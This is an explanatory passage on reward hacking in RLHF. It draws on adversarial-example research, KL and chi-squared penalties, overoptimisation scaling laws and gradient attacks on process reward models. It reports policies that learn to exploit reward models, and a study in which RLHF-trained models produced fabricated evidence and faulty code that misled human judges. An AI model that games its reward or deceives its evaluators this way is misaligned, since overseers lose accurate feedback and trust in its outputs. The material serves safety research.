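# What research on adversarial examples predicts for making reward models harder to exploit

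## Reward models, adversarial examples and why they were compared

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a numerical score. AI developers use it in place of human judges because training a language model takes far more judgments than people can supply. Training pushes the language model, called the policy, towards responses that score well. Because the reward model only approximates human judgment, the policy can learn to raise its score while the true quality of its answers stalls or falls, which researchers call reward hacking.

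Researchers have studied a similar problem in image classifiers since 2013. A small, deliberate change to a picture, found by search, can make an otherwise accurate classifier give a wrong label. Pictures changed this way are called adversarial examples. More than a decade of attempts to prevent them has produced many findings, a lot of them discouraging. If reward models are vulnerable in the same way, and the policy acts as an attacker, those findings should predict how reward models fail and which repairs will last.

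### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Human judges are inconsistent when they have to put a number on an answer, so developers usually ask them which of two answers is better. To turn such choices into scores they need a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as simple and widely used:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

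Here x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance.

Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the human choices. For a pair in which the judge preferred response y_w and rejected y_l, the loss is

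loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the network ranks correctly by one point, 0.69 for a tie, and 1.31 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by one point. Gradient descent therefore adjusts the network most in response to pairs that it ranks wrongly, and very little in response to pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

Only differences between scores enter this formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. The loss constrains the scores only through the responses in the dataset, so the score for a kind of response that no judge saw depends on how the network extrapolates.

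The dataset can be quite small compared with the space of possible answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, and had them rank four to nine responses to each of 33,000 training prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels used to train the reward model were quite noisy.

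Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy against it. The policy writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference policy, the model from which training starts. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average, over responses that the policy itself writes, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), and its unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports runs with β = 0.05, at which a policy 20 nats from its starting point pays one point of reward. With larger reward models the experimenters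 lowered β to 0.0325, reasoning that a better reward model is harder to over-optimise.

InstructGPT's developers added the KL penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) adds that it keeps the policy's output close to the samples on which the reward model was trained. RLHF's designers thus already expected the reward model's scores to go wrong somewhere away from that data, and one can read the KL term as an attacker's budget.

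### Adversarial examples as a search problem

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described adversarial examples as inputs with small but intentionally worst-case changes that make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. In their best-known demonstration, they changed how GoogLeNet, an image network, classified a photograph by altering each pixel by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

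To test a defence against small changes, researchers must first define "small". *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts with an attack model that gives each input x a set S of changes the attacker may make. The paper uses the ℓ∞ ball, which contains every change that moves no coordinate by more than a fixed amount ε. For an image, the attacker may alter all the pixels, but each only slightly. Other norms give balls of other shapes (the ℓ2 ball limits the straight-line distance), and an attacker who must stay inside any such ball is called norm-bounded.

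Inside the ball, an attack is a search for the point where the model's loss is highest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) carries it out as follows. Start at a random point in the ball. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each coordinate, the direction that makes the model's error worse. Move every coordinate a small step α in that direction. If the result has left the ball, project it back to the nearest point inside, which for the ℓ∞ ball just means clipping each coordinate. Then repeat until the loss stops rising. In symbols, one step is

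x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign( ∇_x L(θ, x_t, y) ) )

with L the loss, θ the model's weights, y the correct label and Π the projection. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced, takes a single step of size ε.

Such a search may miss the worst point, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found many distinct peaks of nearly the same height, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They did not rule out a few isolated, much higher peaks that gradient-based searches rarely find.

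The same set-up gives a recipe for defence. Adversarial training looks for weights that do well on the worst input in each ball:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on whatever the attack returns. In practice, the developer attacks each batch of examples with PGD, then updates the weights on the altered batch. Against the strongest attacks in their tests, the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept an accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 46% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The min-max form is attractive because if the loss is low for every change in S, no change in S fools the network. This guarantee does not extend to changes outside S.

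### A worked example

A linear scorer shows how changes too small to notice can add up. Suppose a scorer multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of size 0.1 (some positive, some negative) and sums the results. An attacker who may shift each input by at most 0.01 can raise the score most by moving every input the full 0.01, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each shift adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, so all 1,000 together add 1.0.

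If the score is treated as a Bradley-Terry reward, two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred over the other. After the attacker alters one of them, its chance rises to 73%, even though no single input changed by more than 0.01.

Shifts of the same size in random directions have almost no effect, because most of the thousand contributions cancel. The score would typically move by about 0.03, and the preference would stay within one percentage point of 50%. The attack works because its shifts align with the weights, and its effect grows with the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the same attack moves the score by 10 points and the preference to over 99.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general rule that, for n weights of average size m, aligned shifts of size ε move the score by ε × m × n.

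A Bradley-Terry model with a linear score is logistic regression on the difference between two inputs. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports an attack on a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range. In another experiment, with a deeper network, training on random noise gave hardly any protection. The network still misclassified between 86% and 90% of the adversarial digits, while adversarial training reduced a similar network's error from 89.4% to 17.9%.

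The linear explanation may not fully carry over to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which networks behaved less linearly along the attack direction than along a random one, the opposite of what the explanation requires. The example is best taken as showing that many small aligned changes can produce a large one, not as an explanation of every adversarial example.

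Text poses a separate difficulty because an attacker can't change a word by 0.01. They can instead swap or insert whole words, or change the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) uses the embedding approach. It adapts PGD to reward model training by taking one gradient step within an ℓ2 ball around the embeddings.

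A reward model's score also has no correct label to check it against. A higher score is an error only if the response doesn't deserve it, so experimenters need a separate measure of quality. They use a gold reward, a stand-in for true quality that may be human judges, a stronger model or a designated reward model. Under the basic criterion in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), an attack succeeds when it produces two responses that the reward model and the gold reward rank in opposite orders. In the worked example, the rise from 50% to 73% is the scorer's error only because the altered response is no better than the original.

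### Where the comparison came from

The idea that a learning system in effect attacks its own reward goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They listed several causes of reward hacking, including that rewards for abstract goals would have to come from neural networks, which were known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. They noted that a learned reward over many dimensions may have absurdly high values along at least one of them.

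"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" pointed out, under the heading "Adversarial Reward Functions", that an agent searches for ways to score highly while its reward function is fixed and cannot respond. The paper suggested making the reward function an agent too, one that looks for situations the learning system rates highly and a human rates poorly. It compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another tries to detect them. The checking agent would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks, and that condition is hard to meet.

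Bukharin and colleagues point out that the people who proposed this method never implemented it, and that paying human annotators to find the disagreements would have been expensive. Amodei and colleagues also recommended ordinary adversarial training for learned rewards, but expected it to address only part of the problem. Their running example was a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and therefore shuts its eyes. Making the mess-detecting network more robust would not help, because the network is already working correctly.

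*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) again compared reward models to classifiers, but noted that an agent can only give the reward model inputs it can bring about in its environment, whereas an attacker can give an image classifier any input. This restriction is serious for a robot but much weaker for a language model, because its response goes straight into the reward model as text.

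The fullest version of the argument is Gleave (2023), *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay from the safety research nonprofit FAR AI. Gleave observes that most plans for making a powerful model safe depend on helper models, such as reward models, to train the main model or check it. If every current system is open to attack, these helpers are too. Gleave argues that the risk then depends on whether the main model has an incentive to exploit the helpers and on its ability to do so, which grows with computing power and with knowledge of how the helpers work.

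Gleave's ratings, which he calls subjective, depend mostly on the main model's incentive to exploit its helper. He gives the main model a medium ability to do so both in reinforcement learning on a reward model and in imitation learning, where a model copies human demonstrations. But he rates the overall risk high for reinforcement learning and low to medium for imitation. In reinforcement learning, fooling the helper directly raises the reward that the main model trains on, so exploitation is part of the objective, while imitation offers no such gain. The argument doesn't require a scheming model, since Gleave allows that the adversary may be just gradient descent.

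His evidence came mostly from systems other than reward models. Image classifiers were still easy to attack after nearly ten years of work on defences. In Go, he and his collaborators had trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a superhuman program, and it won 97% of its games against one version. They had picked Go because they expected such programs to be unusually hard to exploit. These results make it reasonable to assume by default that reward models are vulnerable, but they don't show how quickly a policy finds the weaknesses or how much damage results. Readers of the essay also disputed whether regular retraining on fresh human judgments would keep the problem small.

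Four findings about classifiers yield predictions that experiments on reward models can now test. One is that classifiers get part of their accuracy from non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that an attacker can easily reverse or fake. If reward models rely on such patterns too, high accuracy on held-out preference pairs is no evidence that a policy will fail to exploit the reward model. Another is that classifiers show robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked inputs from outside the training set starts to fall as adversarial training continues. For reward models, this would limit how much a developer gains from more training on the same collection of exploits.

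Adversarial training has also tended to protect classifiers against the attack used in training but much less against others, so a reward model hardened against swapped words might still give high scores to a stylistic trick that the policy discovers. Many published defences also failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. A policy in training continually adapts to the reward model that scores it, so tests with a fixed set of attacks will probably overstate how robust the reward model is over a long training run.

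## How a policy trained by reinforcement learning differs from a norm-bounded attacker

Predictions from classifier research apply to reward models only to the extent that a policy searches for errors the way a classifier's attacker does. Both searches optimise against a fixed network, but under different limits. The limits on the policy determine which of the reward model's errors it learns to exploit.

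### The two problems side by side

A norm-bounded attacker maximises the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) over changes δ no larger than ε. RLHF instead maximises E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) over policies π, where y is now a response.

| | Norm-bounded attacker | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | A hard limit ε on the change to each input | A price β for each nat of KL divergence, with no upper limit |
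| Starting point | One ordinary input with a known label | The reference policy's whole distribution over responses |
| Knowledge | Usually the model's gradients | Only the scores of responses it has sampled |
| Objective | The worst error on each input separately | The highest average score over all prompts |
| Success | The model gives a wrong label | The score rises and true quality does not |

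The limit ε restricts how far an input may move, whereas the KL penalty depends on how rare a response was under the reference policy. A completely different answer can incur a small penalty if the reference policy often writes it, while one strange typo in a familiar answer can incur a large one. The KL penalty also sets no hard limit, so a policy can move any distance from the reference policy if the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

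PGD uses the model's gradient, whereas proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses only the reward model's scores. Security researchers call this black-box access. It gives the policy less information than PGD has, though the policy receives a very large number of scores during training.

Averaging reward over prompts also changes which errors matter. A trick that gains one point on half of all prompts raises the average by 0.5, while one that gains 100 points on one prompt in a thousand raises it by only 0.1. A norm-bounded attacker, which attacks each input separately, would identify the 100-point error as the worst. Training the policy favours the one-point trick because a single set of weights has to produce the responses to every prompt.

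The last difference in the table is the hardest to handle. Researchers who study small perturbations assume that a small enough perturbation doesn't affect the true label, so any change in the model's prediction is a mistake. A policy can write anything, including a better answer, so only a gold reward can distinguish an exploit from successful training.

### What the KL penalty permits

One can work out exactly which policy the KL-penalised objective favours. Fix a prompt and define

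π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z. Now put this expression in place of r in the objective. The terms containing π_ref cancel, which leaves

E[ r(y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π = π*. The best policy therefore multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with that response's reward.

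Suppose the reference policy writes a certain exploit once in a million responses. The reward model scores the exploit Δ points above every other response, and scores all the others equally. With p = 0.000001, the exploit's share of the optimal policy's responses is

p · e^(Δ/β) / ( 1 − p + p · e^(Δ/β) )

The table below gives this share for three values of Δ/β. Its second column converts each ratio to points of reward at β = 0.05, the setting that "Unpacking DPO and PPO" reports.

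| Δ/β | Reward advantage at β = 0.05 | Exploit's share of responses | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 points | about 2% | 0.2 nats |
| 13.8 | 0.69 points | 50% | 6.2 nats |
| 20 | 1 point | 99.8% | 13.8 nats |

A one-point reward advantage is only a modest predicted preference, but at this β it turns a one-in-a-million response into nearly all of the policy's output. The change is abrupt, since the exploit is still uncommon at half a point.

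If the reference policy produces an exploit with probability one in a million, a policy that always produces it is about 14 nats (log 1,000,000) from the reference in KL divergence. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, the divergence would rise only to about 21 nats, because the logarithm grows slowly. An attacker confined to an ε-ball has no equivalent option, because it cannot choose a point outside the ball, however much that point would increase the loss.

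The calculation is the same whether the one-in-a-million response is an exploit or really is better than the rest. In the second case, it describes successful training.

### Best-of-n sampling as a smaller budget

Developers can also optimise against a reward model without training a policy at all. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared this with reinforcement learning by giving its cost in the same unit:

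KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be a response's rank by reward among the reference policy's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single response sampled from the reference policy is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n has probability density n · u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density over best-of-n responses gives the formula. It is exact if no two responses tie, and ties can only lower the KL divergence. With n = 1,000, the divergence is therefore at most about 5.9 nats.

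Best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely as before. With n = 1,000, the exploit in the example goes from one response in a million to about one in a thousand. A policy with the same KL divergence, 5.9 nats, but without that limit could write the exploit in about 48% of its responses. Two methods with the same KL divergence can therefore use a particular exploit at very different rates, so KL alone is a poor summary of how hard a policy has attacked.

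### An exploit has to turn up before the policy can learn it

Training may never reach the optimal policy π*, because PPO learns from responses that the policy has already written. If each update uses 512 samples, an exploit that the reference policy writes once in 10,000 responses first appears after about 20 updates on average. A one-in-a-million exploit takes about 1,950 updates on average, with a 37% chance of taking longer, and a one-in-a-billion exploit takes nearly two million.

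For rare exploits, sampling limits the policy much more than the KL penalty does. If an exploit's probability under the initial policy drops from one in a million to one in a billion, the KL divergence needed to produce it reliably rises by about seven nats, but the expected number of samples needed to find it grows a thousandfold.

These waiting times assume that the exploit's probability stays fixed until the policy first writes it, which is often wrong. If the reward model overrates length, a slightly longer answer scores slightly higher, and each update makes still longer answers more likely. The policy can gradually reach an extreme response that the reference policy would almost never have written. Training can't build up an exploit this way if it raises the score only when every word is in place.

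A gradient-based attacker doesn't rely on sampling, so it can find inputs that no policy would reach. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, used gradients to search for token sequences that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, would score highly. Llama 2-chat gave the best sequence they found a log-probability of about −1,340, or a probability of roughly 1 in 10^582. A policy that wrote this sequence in just 1% of its responses would incur a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. Such an input demonstrates an error in the reward model, but a KL-penalised policy would have neither the means nor a reason to exploit it. The next section covers experiments that test how often this happens by running both kinds of search on the same reward model.

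### How gold reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold reward", to stand in for true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They optimised against each proxy, mostly with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, and tracked the gold reward.

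In each case the gold reward first rose and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these formulas fitted well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · ( a − b · d )

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · ( a − b · log d )

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a is the early rate of improvement and b is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that rate. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

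A developer should stop optimizing where the slope is zero. Best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b) and loses its whole gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and loses its whole gain at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. The policy declines more slowly, but the proxy score keeps rising in both cases, so a developer can't use it to detect the decline.

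Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but not a higher gold reward, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy changes in each step, which slows its drift even without an explicit penalty.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. The optimal policy derived above would use less KL than best-of-n, because it is defined as the policy that earns the most reward for a given KL. Much of the KL in real training evidently comes from changes that don't affect reward. This is another reason not to use KL to compare how strongly different methods optimise.

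Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit the reward model noticeably more than a smaller one. Their 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold reward at almost the same KL as their 1.2-billion-parameter policy, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. But they compared only two policies, both from the GPT-3 generation. They didn't think their models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

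Other researchers have since found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward, the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a much larger gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their new law, which also accounts for the amount of preference data, explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The general pattern seems reliable, although the gold reward in all three studies was itself a model.

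Random noise in the reward model can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy score is true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Selecting responses with higher proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, and each extra point of proxy score brings, on average,

Var(X) / ( Var(X) + Var(Z) )

points of quality. If the two variances are equal, the developer gets half of the improvement that the proxy promises, but quality never goes down. Gao and colleagues concluded that most of the decline came from the policy leaving the region where the proxy had learned a valid pattern. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data, for example, and the proxy will go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

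### What happens when large errors are not rare enough

In "Catastrophic Goodhart", Kwa and colleagues write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the response's true value and X is the reward model's error. They find that whether a KL penalty protects V depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

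Their proof makes responses with rewards above some high threshold t slightly more likely, so that they occur with probability c/t for some constant c. Take a case where the reference policy exceeds reward t with probability 1/t³, and let c = 10:

- With t = 1,000, the probability of such a response rises from one in a billion to 1%. The average reward goes up by about 15 points, at a cost of 0.15 nats.
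- With t = 1,000,000, the probability rises from 1 in 10^18 to 1 in 100,000. The average reward again goes up by about 15 points, but the cost is only 0.0003 nats.

If the tail shrinks exponentially instead, as e^(−t), the same procedure adds about 10 points and requires about 10 nats of KL divergence. Raising the threshold does not reduce the divergence required per point. With a heavy tail, the sum Z in the formula for π* is infinite, so no optimal policy exists for any β.

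Nearly all of the modified policy's responses are ones the reference policy would have written anyway. So if V is light-tailed, its average barely changes while the reward increases without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result for light tails. If X and V are independent and both light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution, then the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β shrinks towards zero. Independence is the hardest of these conditions to meet, and they think real reward models violate it.

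To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. Samples of this size can't rule out a heavy tail further out. A model with a limited input length can't strictly have a heavy tail, but its rewards may behave as if they had one over the range that matters.

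PPO would also struggle to find the catastrophic policies. The second policy above depends on responses with a probability of 1 in 10^18, which no training run would sample unless a series of smaller improvements led the policy toward them. The theorem shows that low KL doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't imply that ordinary training will end in catastrophe. A developer can also avoid the problem by capping the reward, if no legitimate outcome deserves a score above the cap.

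If open reward models are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, and that whatever earns a response an undeserved score also tends to make it worse. The calculation for independent noise also predicts no decline, which fits their suggestion.

### Penalties that charge more for rare responses

Since the KL penalty makes rare exploits so cheap, several researchers have proposed replacing it or adding to it. Their main candidate is the chi-squared divergence:

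χ²( π ‖ π_ref ) = E[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] − 1

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref over the policy's own responses, whereas chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. If a policy always writes an exploit that the reference policy writes one time in a million, its KL divergence is about 14 and its chi-squared divergence is about one million.

When a policy moves away from the reference policy, the reward model's average error can grow by at most σ · √χ², where σ is the standard deviation of that error on the reference policy's responses. A developer can measure σ. Suppose the reference policy writes an exploit once in a million responses, and the reward model overrates it by 10 points but is otherwise perfect. Then σ is 0.01, too small to notice in most tests. A policy that always writes the exploit has √χ² = 1,000, so the bound allows an increase of 0.01 × 1,000 =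 10 points, which is the actual increase. KL divergence and σ alone do not give such a bound.

A chi-squared penalty also changes the optimal policy, so that a response's probability rises in proportion to its reward advantage instead of exponentially. At Δ/β = 20, the exploit makes up about 11 in a million responses under chi-squared, compared with 99.8% under KL. A developer would not use the same β for both penalties, so these numbers overstate the practical difference, but no choice of β makes the growth under KL linear. The drawback is that chi-squared limits the probability of a rare excellent answer just as much.

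In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) built this idea into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the formula for π* to train a policy directly on preference pairs. Their version changes one line of DPO to combine chi-squared with KL. They prove that the amount of data it needs to match a given good policy depends on how well the dataset covers that policy. Methods without this protection can need data that covers every policy they might choose, including bad ones. The proof assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and they show that no method can give the same guarantee for preferences in general.

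In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a chi-squared penalty from a definition of reward hacking. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves true reward lower than the base policy's. They prove that the penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. The penalty applies to the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it chooses.

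Laidlaw and colleagues tested chi-squared and KL penalties on traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose control and RLHF. In every environment, applying the penalty to the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions gave higher true reward than applying it to actions alone. The chi-squared penalty was less sensitive than KL to the choice of coefficient and often did better. These experiments are more direct evidence than the work of Huang and colleagues, which Laidlaw and colleagues regard as mainly theoretical.

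Neither proposal has displaced KL. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations still used a KL penalty as of 2026, and alternatives have tended to appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next. The theoretical paper *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) describes chi-squared mixed with KL as the stronger safeguard against over-optimisation, but notes that such alternatives still lacked a unified analysis.

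### When the human judge is wrong too

So far "true quality" has meant whatever the gold reward measures. If the gold reward is the judgment of a person with limited time, a policy may learn to fool that person as well as the reward model. The people checking for exploits would then mistake them for improvements.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to check it. The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They saw responses from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

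After RLHF, the judges' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setting, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On question answering, the share of wrong answers that the judges approved rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model built for the task, and from 47% to 70% with a general one. On programming, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models produced more convincing fabricated evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the judges' own tests.

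In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the training program had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passages. Because the policy could not work out the right answers to these questions and the reward model could not check them, the policy could improve only by sounding persuasive. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

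When Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. They fixed only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy was barely better than chance, but the reward hacking didn't return, so the passages can't be the whole explanation. Wen and colleagues replied that limiting the information was deliberate, because real judges often can't check everything.

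The criticism doesn't change the finding that judges in the original study approved more wrong answers, but it does undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect by default. A safer conclusion is that a policy can learn to mislead people when its reward model can't check the facts and the policy has no honest way to improve. This could also happen on tasks that are too hard for the policy and its judges.

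The curves in Gao and colleagues' paper do not show such exploits, because their gold reward was correct by definition. They acknowledged that the gap between what people approve and what people want is a separate source of over-optimisation. This problem rarely arises in norm-bounded attacks on image classifiers, because the experimenter already has a trusted label for the original picture.

### A closer match in classifier research

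Some research on adversarial examples considers attackers who aren't limited to small changes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that the usual limit fits few real attackers. They looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make an undetectable change and couldn't find a compelling one. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Spammers can make an image from scratch that carries their advertisement past the filter, instead of slightly altering a random picture.

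Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers by what they may submit. The most restricted may only change an input in ways that nobody can detect. Some may change it visibly if they preserve its content, others may submit anything that looks genuine, and others may submit anything that carries a required payload. The least restricted may submit any input.

A policy is at the unrestricted end of the range of attackers, since it can write any text. It is even less constrained than a spammer, who has to deliver a payload, because its responses only have to score highly. The KL penalty pulls the policy some way back towards responses that look genuine, but it discourages other responses without ruling them out. The policy is at a disadvantage to human attackers in one respect, because it has to come across an exploit in its own samples.

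In most research on adversarial examples, the defender moves first by committing to a model, and the attacker then adapts to it. This order is harder for the defender. RLHF with a fixed reward model follows the same order, although a developer who retrains the reward model gets another turn.

Two competitions for unrestricted attacks used human judgment instead of an ε-ball to decide whether an attack was valid. A gold reward plays a similar role for a policy. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest in which attackers had full access to each defence and could submit any image that people found unambiguous. A defence won only if it made no confident mistakes. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a later contest that allowed large, visible changes to photographs as long as people could still recognise the contents.

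These contests are a better guide to reward models than tests of robustness inside a small norm ball, because a reward model that scores every slightly altered response correctly may still overrate a response that has changed more. The comparison is imperfect because contest organisers could discard any picture that people found ambiguous. Reward models have to score responses on which human judges disagree, and the policy earns reward on those prompts too.

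## What gradient attacks and trained policies find in reward models

Testing the same reward model with a gradient attack and a trained policy shows whether they find different errors. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Under Attack* with process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. They used mathematics problems, where the gold reward is whether the final answer is correct.

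The tests covered three open models: Skywork-o1-Open-PRM at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. At each step, the Skywork models estimate the chance that the solution will end correctly, so the last step's score is used as the score for the whole solution. The Qwen model is designed to detect the first error, so its lowest step score is used instead. If three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the solution gets 0.8 under the Skywork rule and 0.2 under the Qwen rule.

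### Fixed edits

In the first test, which involved no search, Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o edit existing solutions in eight ways. Four changed only the wording or order of the text, so the score should have stayed the same. The other four broke the link between question and solution or added a false assumption, so the score should have dropped sharply. The table gives the average change in score for six of the edits, on a scale from 0 to 1.

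| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Reorder text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes of wording had little or no effect on either model's scores, as they should. But replacing the solution with one to a different problem lowered the score by an average of only 0.32 for one model and 0.20 for the other. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these models mostly detect fluent mathematical writing and do not verify the reasoning. That seems too strong for the Qwen model, which heavily penalised changed numbers and false assumptions. The paper also describes Skywork as the more reliable model at detecting an unrelated question, which conflicts with its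 own averages, since Qwen's score dropped more.

### Tokens added to a flawed solution

The second test was a gradient attack. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Tiwari and colleagues gave each position in the attack sequence a probability distribution over the whole list so that they could search over tokens with gradients. They adjusted the probabilities while gradually increasing a penalty on uncertainty, until each distribution put nearly all its probability on one token.

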